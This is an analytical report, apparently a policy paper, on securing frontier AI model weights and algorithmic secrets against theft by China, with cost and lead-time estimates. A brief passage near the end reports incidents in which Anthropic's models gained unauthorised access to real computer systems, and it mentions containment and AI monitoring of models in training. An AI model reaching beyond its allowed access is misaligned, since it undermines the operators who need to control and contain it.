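In April 2026, a group of senators sent AI companies a letter, published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), asking whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights and requesting answers by 26 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators also asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights.

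Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defenses. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead at a click. His warning is too strong for today's models, since the lead would start to grow back, but it may be close to the truth for a model that can do AI research. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of the Reuters report on the letter, Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known, a looser statement than the one in the safety report.

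A later incident at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for business customers, did involve weights. The company discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, it said that the attacker had reached "incomplete model weights" in a limited number of accounts, as David (2026) recounts in *Fireworks AI Breach*. The company's wording could mean either partial copies or unfinished models.

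This case has little to do with the Western lead. Fireworks doesn't develop frontier models, and investigators blamed a criminal group seeking money, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. But the case shows how a victim can miss the loss of weights. Fireworks needed a month and an outside security firm to discover the loss. At Uber, a Fireworks customer, the attacker logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' data, and David reports that Uber's alerts never went off.

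Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never learn that its weights were stolen. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying the weights trivial for anyone with unrestricted access to them. A company that did notice might keep quiet, and intelligence agencies have their own reasons for secrecy. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese AI models (2026) has a classified annex.

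Still, some evidence suggests that stolen weights have contributed little to China's progress so far. If Chinese developers regularly had the best American weights, their models would probably be less than four to nine months behind, and K3 would be better at hacking. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told a hearing that the leading AI researchers he had spoken to all attributed China's progress to distillation and access to American chips. The House Homeland Security Committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and none of its five headline findings mentions stolen weights.

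None of this would reveal a stolen model that an intelligence service kept to itself. It also doesn't show that the companies could stop a serious attempt. At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that the United States could not safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to an account by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore a poor guide to p, the probability of theft in the coming years, especially since China's motive has grown.

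### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union's theft of the atomic bomb design is a precedent, because a country that was behind copied the leader's most important technology. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, began passing information to Soviet intelligence in 1941. In June 1945, a few weeks before the first American test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass also passed on information from Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

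The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The Soviet test came about four years after the American one, so by his estimate espionage shortened a gap of five or six years by between a fifth and a third. The same share of a seven-month lead would be 1.4 to 2.3 months, far less than the six months assumed in the example for premise 3.

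Spying could not save the Soviet Union more time because spies could not steal the material for the bomb. The country had very little uranium in 1945 and had to find and mine more, and its first reactor for producing plutonium started up only in 1948. Soviet physicists also had to check much of what the spies sent, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, suspected a trick. Similarly, stolen weights would not give a Chinese developer the chips it needs, and fear of hidden triggers could make it spend time checking the weights.

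The comparison also suggests that theft can go unnoticed for years. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after the Soviet test, and Hall's spying did not become public until the 1990s.

In other ways, stolen weights would be more useful than the bomb's design. The design is useless without factories, whereas a Chinese developer already has enough chips to run a stolen model. The opportunities for theft also last longer, because companies earn money from a model by connecting it to the internet. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to do this while ensuring that nobody can extract the weights.

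But unlike a copied bomb, which remained a threat for decades, a copied model falls behind within months. The Soviet Union also learned from the stolen design how to make more bombs, and its scientists tested an improved design of their own in 1951. Weights alone would not show a Chinese developer how to train the next model. Fuchs gave away the recipe, and its closest equivalent in AI is a company's algorithmic secrets.

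## Algorithmic secrets and copying through model outputs

Stolen weights give a Chinese developer a single model, which newer ones soon overtake, while a stolen training method would improve every model the developer trained afterwards until somebody found a better method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned this technique before its publication could have made each language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

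The thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method. Leading Chinese developers have good engineers and plenty of data. Their main shortage is computing power, which a more efficient method would ease. The first premise could therefore be stronger for secrets than for weights.

### Why secrets are hard to guard

A company can keep its weights on a few well-protected servers, but its methods are also in code on researchers' laptops, in design documents, chat messages and slides for managers, and in the memories of former employees.

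Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. Experts told the RAND researchers that an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Anthropic's ASL-3 limits on outgoing data don't prevent leaks through conversation.

Outsiders can work out other ideas from the product. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem in steps before they answer. Anyone who used the first ones could see that this approach worked, even though the training method was secret.

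Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to list 44 ways of stealing secrets. Most of these also threaten weights, but six are specific to secrets, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, reading their screens over their shoulders, and exploiting what former employees know. The experts worried most about human spying and careless talk. They also thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Companies' own AI tools create a newer risk, because a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show employees material they don't have permission to see.

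### Five levels for secrets

The same researchers adapted RAND's security scale to algorithmic secrets, which they call "algorithmic insights." Their levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each level starts with the protections for weights at the matching SL level and adds more. Many of the additions divide a company into compartments, so that each group of people and systems has access to only one part of the research.

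| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders; private copies of models for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for people who leave | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; monitoring of employees' behaviour; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
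| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; networks cut off from the internet; soundproof and shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel | Likely to change how the whole company operates |
| ISL5 | Isolated, fortified sites; vetted staff; no remote work; living quarters on site | Security takes priority even when systems are down |

A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its secrets. The researchers describe a company that protects its weights at SL4 and its secrets at SL2 because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. So a company could keep a promise to reach SL4 and still leave its research vulnerable to any competent criminal group.

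Even the top levels, ISL4 and ISL5, would not fully protect secrets. At ISL4, compartments would limit how much a planted employee could learn, but the company would still struggle to identify that employee. Vetting at ISL5 would help, though imperfectly. RAND's researchers consider complete isolation of secrets extremely difficult and "possibly even infeasible". Strict compartments also prevent AI researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which they often need to do. Companies might need government help at both levels, and the special buildings and vetting programmes could take years to prepare.

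Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while those from the intelligence services mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Both groups accepted that strong measures are costly, but they disagreed about whether a company's secrets are valuable enough to justify the cost. RAND deliberately left that question open.

Aschenbrenner was more optimistic about keeping secrets. In Situational Awareness, he guessed that only dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, although thousands had access in 2024. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But trading firms don't sell the public a product that reveals part of their methods, and they are less likely to be top targets for Chinese intelligence.

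### Testing the tenfold to hundredfold estimate

Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that American secrets, if companies could defend them, might be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that better methods roughly triple performance per unit of compute each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold advantage about four, so the estimate would hold only if Chinese methods were about two to four years behind.

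The measured lag of Chinese models allows a rough test. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the same researchers. Together with the threefold gain from methods, this makes progress equivalent to 15 times as much compute each year. If A is the total American advantage in compute and methods multiplied together, the expected lag in months is

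12 × log(A) / log(15).

The table shows the result for two of the published compute ratios, the AI Futures Project's factor of five and the Institute for Progress's factor of 16.

| American advantage in compute | Lag if methods are equal | Lag if American methods are worth 10 times the compute | Lag if they are worth 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 22 months | 33 months |

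The measured lag is four to nine months, so Chinese developers' methods don't seem to be ten times worse. Distillation could hide part of an American advantage by making Chinese models better than their developers' methods alone would allow. But even if it has cut the lag from 14 months to seven, American methods would be only about five times better assuming the lower compute ratio, and about 1.5 times better assuming the higher one. This calculation is crude, because a country's total compute isn't the amount one company uses for one model, and benchmark scores may overstate Chinese models' abilities, but the error would have to be large for the true factor to be 100.

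This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because his estimate was for secrets that companies kept. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless their security improved. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that Chinese spies were already downloading all the American labs' research and code every night. If ideas moved that freely, only the shortage of chips would hold China back, and at a ratio of five this would produce the same seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured. But the lag would also be the same if Chinese researchers had read the ideas in published papers or discovered them independently.

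Reasoning models are the best case to check because Aschenbrenner expected reinforcement learning to be part of the next big breakthrough. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing how it was trained, which made the method available to everyone else. How much DeepSeek learned from the outputs of American models is disputed, but no public evidence suggests that it needed espionage.

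DeepSeek also contributed its own methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget, and they credit this partly to better algorithms. But the training cost DeepSeek reported, 5.6 million dollars, covered only V3's final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over 500 million.

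### Theft, hiring, publication and rediscovery

A security commitment works most directly against theft, whether by hackers, planted employees or staff who copy documents. It does less to stop rivals from learning secrets by hiring a lab's staff. A company can limit what each employee knows and remind people of their duties when they leave, but they will still remember what they learned. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets.

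Hiring can be hard to distinguish from theft. In 2022, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose case is described below, discussed a library on Google's internal network with the head of a Chinese start-up, who asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job, according to messages that The Wire China reported from his trial.

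Companies decide what to publish. ISL4 includes a review of publications, which a company could promise without building anything. American companies had already become more secretive by 2024, when Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. But Chinese developers have continued to publish methods that American companies might have preferred to keep secret.

No security measure prevents researchers in China from having the same idea as a Western lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an idea stays valuable, before others find it or something better replaces it, its "shelf life", and they think it can range from weeks to years. Shelf life limits how much advantage secrecy can preserve. If a Chinese team would discover a method on its own in four months, stopping a spy from stealing it preserves at most four months of advantage from that method.

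American companies may still make such discoveries sooner. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so companies with more chips find them faster. If that is right, China's chip shortage slows independent discovery there and makes secrets somewhat more valuable. An American company that loses its secrets could also find new ones faster than its Chinese rivals could.

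### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented Chinese theft from an American AI company was of trade secrets about computing infrastructure, not weights or training methods. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The trade secrets in them concerned Google's own AI chips, the machines that connect thousands of chips into a supercomputer, the software that assigns work to them, and a network card. A developer could use this material to build and run data centres, but would still need to know how to train a good model.

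Google had restricted this material to employees who needed it for their work. It also monitored data leaving its network and checked employees' activity for suspicious patterns, two protections that RAND lists at ISL3. In December 2023, Google noticed some new uploads, and Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. This was 19 months after his first upload, and he had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

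In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages of material. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit him of theft or grant a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up.

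The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria found that prosecutors hadn't proved this and threw out those seven convictions in August, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

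The trial produced no sign that Google's secrets had helped a Chinese developer. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anyone. His start-up, Zhisuan, had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. Several large Chinese investors had turned down an earlier version of the project, one of them because it gave too little technical detail to judge. A recruiter had told Ding that Google's systems were so specific to the company that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. This suggests that documents about those systems would also be hard for other companies to use.

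Ding downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before he resigned, so he may have intended to use them in China. The case can't show what he would have achieved if Google had not found out in time. But an ordinary employee at a company with better security than most copied secrets for a year without being stopped.

Washington has continued to treat the case as a matter of national security, and in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements came from long-term research, investment and open cooperation, and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, Associated Press reported. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But the indictment describes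 a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital.

### How distillation differs from stealing weights

To distil a model, a developer needs only its answers to a large number of questions. Developers often do this with their own models, for example to make a small, cheap model behave more like a large one. American companies object when competitors distil their models in breach of the terms of use.

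Distillation gives the copier less than stealing the weights would, since theft provides the complete model immediately. A copier who distils a model needs a reasonably good model to start with and the chips to train it further, and gains only the abilities that show in the original model's answers. Distillation also can't be used to copy a model that a company keeps to itself.

On the other hand, the copier can start again with every new release, while a thief would need a new break-in or lasting access. Protecting the weights does not prevent this copying, because the company sends out the answers itself. Better detection of suspicious customers can help, as can slower or more limited releases.

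### What the American government alleges

The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

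The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They claim it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but in their summary of these effects they don't estimate how many months or dollars it saves. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

The White House had made a similar accusation earlier. By May 2026, its Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios directs, had published a memo on distillation. The Next Web reports that the White House accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies have condemned the practice, as has the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic calls it "systematic industrial espionage" and alleges that Chinese labs have used thousands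 of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

DeepSeek has disputed part of this. During *Nature*'s peer review of its R1 paper in 2025, its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text written by such models, which is true of most recent language models. Others in China have been more open about the practice. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. It also cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" the labs depend on.

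### How much distillation explains

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But those two American models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so their outputs can't explain how the original V3 and R1 became competitive. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the evidence is less relevant to DeepSeek's first big success.

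The quantities also suggest that distillation supplements a developer's own training. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A few billion distilled tokens would be well under one percent of that, far too few to replace the initial stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge. Much smaller amounts of good data can make a large difference in later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. The agencies mostly describe distillation for these later stages. They allege, for example, that MiniMax distilled reasoning and software engineering skills, and that Alibaba used American models to improve its own models' programming and customer service skills.

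Moonshot's K3 shows how quickly a developer might use such data. The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, and used it to train K3, which came out in July. Moonshot would have had only weeks to use the data, enough for late training but not for building a model from scratch. K3 still fell far short of the best American models in the British and American hacking tests, so whatever Moonshot copied did not give K3 all of their abilities.

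The only available figure is the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap, which can be read in two ways. If distillation halves the 13-month lag expected from compute alone, it explains the entire difference between that lag and the measured six and a half months. If it accounts for half of that difference, it explains a little over three months, and some mixture of talent, published research, rediscovery, hiring and theft explains another three.

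### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic gives three reasons why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones: talented researchers, loopholes in export controls that let Chinese companies use restricted chips, and distillation. It adds that Chinese labs use American models as tools to speed up their own research. It doesn't list stolen weights, or secrets stolen through hacking or spying.

The omission is weak evidence that weight theft has mattered little so far. Anthropic knows more than most outsiders about attacks on its own systems, but it also has reasons to emphasise other causes. Accusing Chinese companies of distillation puts the blame on them, while admitting that its weights were stolen would embarrass Anthropic in front of customers and regulators.

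Anthropic also asks the American government to tighten chip controls, make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and promote exports of American AI. These measures would weaken competitors that sell similar services at lower prices and help Anthropic find customers abroad. Its explanation may still be right. Leading researchers pointed to the same two causes, chips and distillation, in conversations with Alperovitch, but they may work for companies with the same interests.

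If Anthropic is right that closing the chip loopholes and stopping distillation could give the West a lead of 12 to 24 months, these two channels now reduce its lead by five to 17 months. Better weight protection would not close either channel.

### The share that weight security can defend

If weight theft has contributed little to China's progress so far, perfect weight security since 2024 would have left the Western lead about where it is now. Weight security is valuable because it prevents future thefts, and how much that helps depends on how long the thief's gain would last.

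If a theft cuts a seven-month lead to zero, the lead is 3.5 months shorter on average while it grows back. Averaged over two years, the loss is only about one month, or roughly a seventh of the lead. If security eliminated a 50 percent chance of such a theft in those two years, the expected saving would be about half a month. Real security would save less, because it can't remove the risk completely and because a thief's shortage of chips already limits the damage.

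Security protects all seven months against spies who could otherwise keep their access and copy every new model. The saving could also be larger for a model that can do AI research by itself. For a single theft of a 2026 model, a seventh is a more reasonable guess. The other six sevenths depend mainly on chips, talent, distillation and the spread of ideas.

Spies with lasting access to a company's systems could probably also read its code and research documents. Measures that keep them out of the whole network would therefore protect these secrets as well as the weights, but simply making a large file harder to copy would not. Public evidence can't establish how much more of the lead protecting secrets would preserve, because nobody has shown how much of China's progress came from stealing them. Protecting ideas that Chinese researchers would soon have found anyway can preserve only a few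 months of the lead.

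## How much protection is possible, and what it costs in speed

Security work widens the Western lead only if it prevents thefts that would otherwise have succeeded and delays Western labs by less time than those thefts would have taken off their lead. Both conditions depend on how well the labs protect their models now and how much better they could protect them.

### Where the companies stand

Companies don't publish their position on RAND's scale, so the available estimates come from people with inside knowledge of them. In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish is a former member of Anthropic's security team and runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI could be misused. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that helps the industry prepare for SL5, gave a similar estimate fifteen months later in *Security*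 (Thiergart, 2025). She thought that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

These judgements are informal, and old for such a fast-moving industry. Anthropic has since said that it meets its own ASL-3 standard, which covers most of the attackers that SL3 should stop, but not employees with access to the weights. That roughly fits Thiergart's estimate. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) summarises a bleaker assessment by Gladstone AI, a company that had unusual access to the labs. Gladstone described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. It also judged that Chinese intelligence could probably already get at model weights, though no confirmed theft supports this.

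If the estimates still hold, the companies can at best stop criminal gangs, and a Chinese intelligence service could break in with a routine operation.

### What SL5 would require

RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It found that some of the necessary tools did not exist yet and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. To give an idea of the effort, RAND recommended two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

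The experts RAND consulted agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones. At the extremes, some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, the second premise is false for China's most determined attempts, however much the companies spend.

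Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have turned RAND's outline into a first draft of a technical standard. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on preparations that take years.

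Under the draft, a company would train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated single-site systems that run only code the company has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even for an undetected thief.

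Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the limit, but a rough calculation shows how one could work. At 90 kilobytes per second, copying a 1.4-terabyte file, the size of Moonshot's K3 when compressed, would take about six months. By then, a Chinese developer that was six months behind would have trained an equally good model itself. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. Bandwidth limits would also do little to protect algorithmic secrets, which Thiergart notes can be just a couple of lines of code.

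The draft has equally strict rules for buildings, staff and chips. Staff would work in windowless, shielded rooms without wireless devices, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Everyone at the company would go through one of five levels of vetting, with the most thorough checks for those who handle weights. The chips would need built-in protections that keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement, and chip makers need years to design such features.

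Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting is good enough without government powers, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content hidden in training data. They are also unsure whether a company can secure long-distance connections against a leading state. If it can't, it might have to give up training one model across several sites.

The isolated network also couldn't serve customers over the internet. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, at which point a model may be worth more used internally than sold. To sell the same model, a company would have to keep another copy on a connected system, which thieves could target instead.

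Outside help therefore matters a great deal at this level. A security expert, unnamed in *Situational Awareness*, told Aschenbrenner that even after a private company's crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level system if this were its top priority. The expert said only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10 percent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, also concludes that state attackers are too strong for any single company. It recommends that governments share classified warnings with the labs and pay for protections that make no commercial sense for one company. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from such a programme, as they disclose. But Anthropic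 reached a similar conclusion about its own abilities when it stopped promising to reach SL4 alone.

### Why partial protection still helps

A company that can't reach SL5 can still make theft more expensive. Ladish thinks leading state hackers can break into almost any target, but the expense forces them to choose which ones to attack. Their best tools exploit flaws in software that its makers haven't discovered. Each use risks exposing the flaw, and developing a replacement tool can cost millions of dollars.

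Under RAND's definitions, SL4 should stop the kind of operation that each top cyber nation can run more than 100 times a year, leaving only a kind that each can run a handful of times. If the American labs were at SL4, Chinese intelligence would have to make stealing a model one of its few top priorities. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was not yet making its most extreme efforts, so the labs only had to stay ahead of its current effort. He expected that effort to grow, and Lohn's 2026 testimony suggests that China's motive has become stronger.

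Partial protection can also limit the damage after a break-in. Constant monitoring and regular searches for intruders may not keep out a first-rate attacker, but they can shorten the time spies have to copy new models. The lab then keeps more of its lead after a theft, even if theft is no less likely.

Security spending achieves much less when it goes to the wrong place. RAND points out that attackers can steal the weights through hacking, bribery or a physical break-in, so strong defences against hackers don't make up for a poorly guarded building. One extra copy of the weights on a less secure system can make all the other defences pointless.

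### Where the delay comes from

On an isolated network, researchers can't download a new tool or dataset directly. Under the draft standard, outside data would first go to a separate staging area, where software checks it for content planted to corrupt a model and people review whatever the software flags. Inside a weight enclave, each program would have to pass tests and receive a signature before researchers could run it. This would also slow some safety research, because people who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights and would have to work inside the enclaves.

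Restricting access to the weights also causes delay, because fewer people can work with the model directly. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much delay this causes.

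Vetting can delay hiring, since an ordinary US government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China. Many of them might not pass a government-style check, and a company that excluded them would lose some of its best people. Thiergart considers official clearances too slow for the industry. She also thinks that dividing work into strict compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Some engineers would leave rather than accept such conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers asked to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

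But the slowdown need not affect everyone. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so SL5 rules would restrict only small groups. The draft standard also lets researchers test new code quickly on the isolated network, as long as they do it outside the enclaves. RAND recommends software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. How much time a company loses therefore depends partly on how well it designs its systems.

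How much security slows a company also depends on when it starts. Aschenbrenner argued that labs will have to accept strict security eventually, and that adopting it in a rush would slow them down much more than adopting it step by step. Companies can order suitable chips and construct shielded buildings while training continues. A company that does this early will wait less if it later decides to hold back a model until its security reaches SL4 or SL5.

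Spending money on security would slow an AI company far less than pausing for a year. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget. If that meant a third less computing power, the company would fall behind by about 1.8 months, assuming the same growth rates as in the calculation for algorithmic secrets. This estimate is very rough, since not all of the money would have gone to chips.

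### What security cost in 2026

The clearest observed slowdown was at OpenAI. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The two-week pause in training also affected Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

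Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects its new safeguards to add an average of 20 percent to the computing power needed for some parts of training from now on. This is partly because other AI models will monitor the models in training. By the same rough method as above, OpenAI would fall behind by about 0.8 months if the increase applied to all its computing power, so the true delay should be shorter. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of its size.

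ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was assigning 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* gives the same number but describes a temporary move during an earlier security campaign, and reports that the engineers also worked on reliability and privacy. Both accounts involve product engineers, so the move probably delayed new features more than the next model.

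Both companies acted mainly for reasons other than theft. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack and separate evidence of Astra's hacking abilities had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment (keeping a model inside the systems it is supposed to stay in). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responded to incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, three of them after an outside testing environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. The measures still overlap with protection against theft, as the table shows. The details for OpenAI come from Security Affairs' *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, and those for Anthropic from eSecurity Planet.

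| Measure | Company | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger encryption of weights | OpenAI | Preventing theft |
| Fewer people with permanent access to systems that hold weights | Anthropic | Preventing theft |
| Blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default | Anthropic | Both |
| Restricted access to networks and tools | OpenAI | Both, mostly containment |
| Isolated environments for testing | OpenAI; outside testers of Anthropic's models | Containment |
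| Monitoring models' reasoning and actions | OpenAI | Containment |

Neither company has said how much of the slowdown came from the measures against theft, so the two-week pause is a poor estimate of how much a promise to stop Chinese spies would slow a company down. Such a promise may cause less delay because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, defences against misbehaving models have much in common with defences against states. If companies have to isolate their systems anyway to contain their own models, preventing theft delays them only by the additional work it requires.

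### When a delay is worth it

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that America would be better off making algorithmic progress at 90 percent of full speed and keeping its lead than going at full speed and having everything stolen. This comparison assumes that spies would certainly succeed without the extra security and certainly fail with it. If neither is certain, the calculation has to include both the delay and the risk of theft.

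L, R and d are the lead, the remaining lead and the delay, as in the formula for premise 3. Let p be the chance that thieves successfully rob at least one leading Western lab if the labs make no commitment, and q the chance if they do. Without the commitment, the expected lead is

(1 − p)L + pR.

With the commitment, the lead is L − d if there is no theft. If there is one, the lead is still R, because the thief gets the newest Western model however long it took to build. The expected lead is then

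(1 − q)(L − d) + qR.

The difference between the two is

change in expected lead = (p − q)(L − R) − (1 − q)d.

So the commitment increases the expected lead if the delay is shorter than (p − q)(L − R) / (1 − q). This allows a longer delay than the simpler formula for premise 3, which counted the delay in full even after a theft.

Suppose theft would cut a six-month lead to one month, and a 10 percent slowdown would shorten the lead by 1.2 months over a year. If p is 100 percent and q is zero, as in Aschenbrenner's comparison, the commitment adds 6 − 1 − 1.2, or 3.8 months, to the expected lead. His conclusion also holds with weaker security, provided that theft is otherwise certain. Even if the measures worked only one time in ten, the commitment would add about 0.4 months, because the delay doesn't shorten the lead any further when the thief succeeds anyway. His conclusion depends much more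 on the assumption that theft is otherwise certain, which the public evidence doesn't support.

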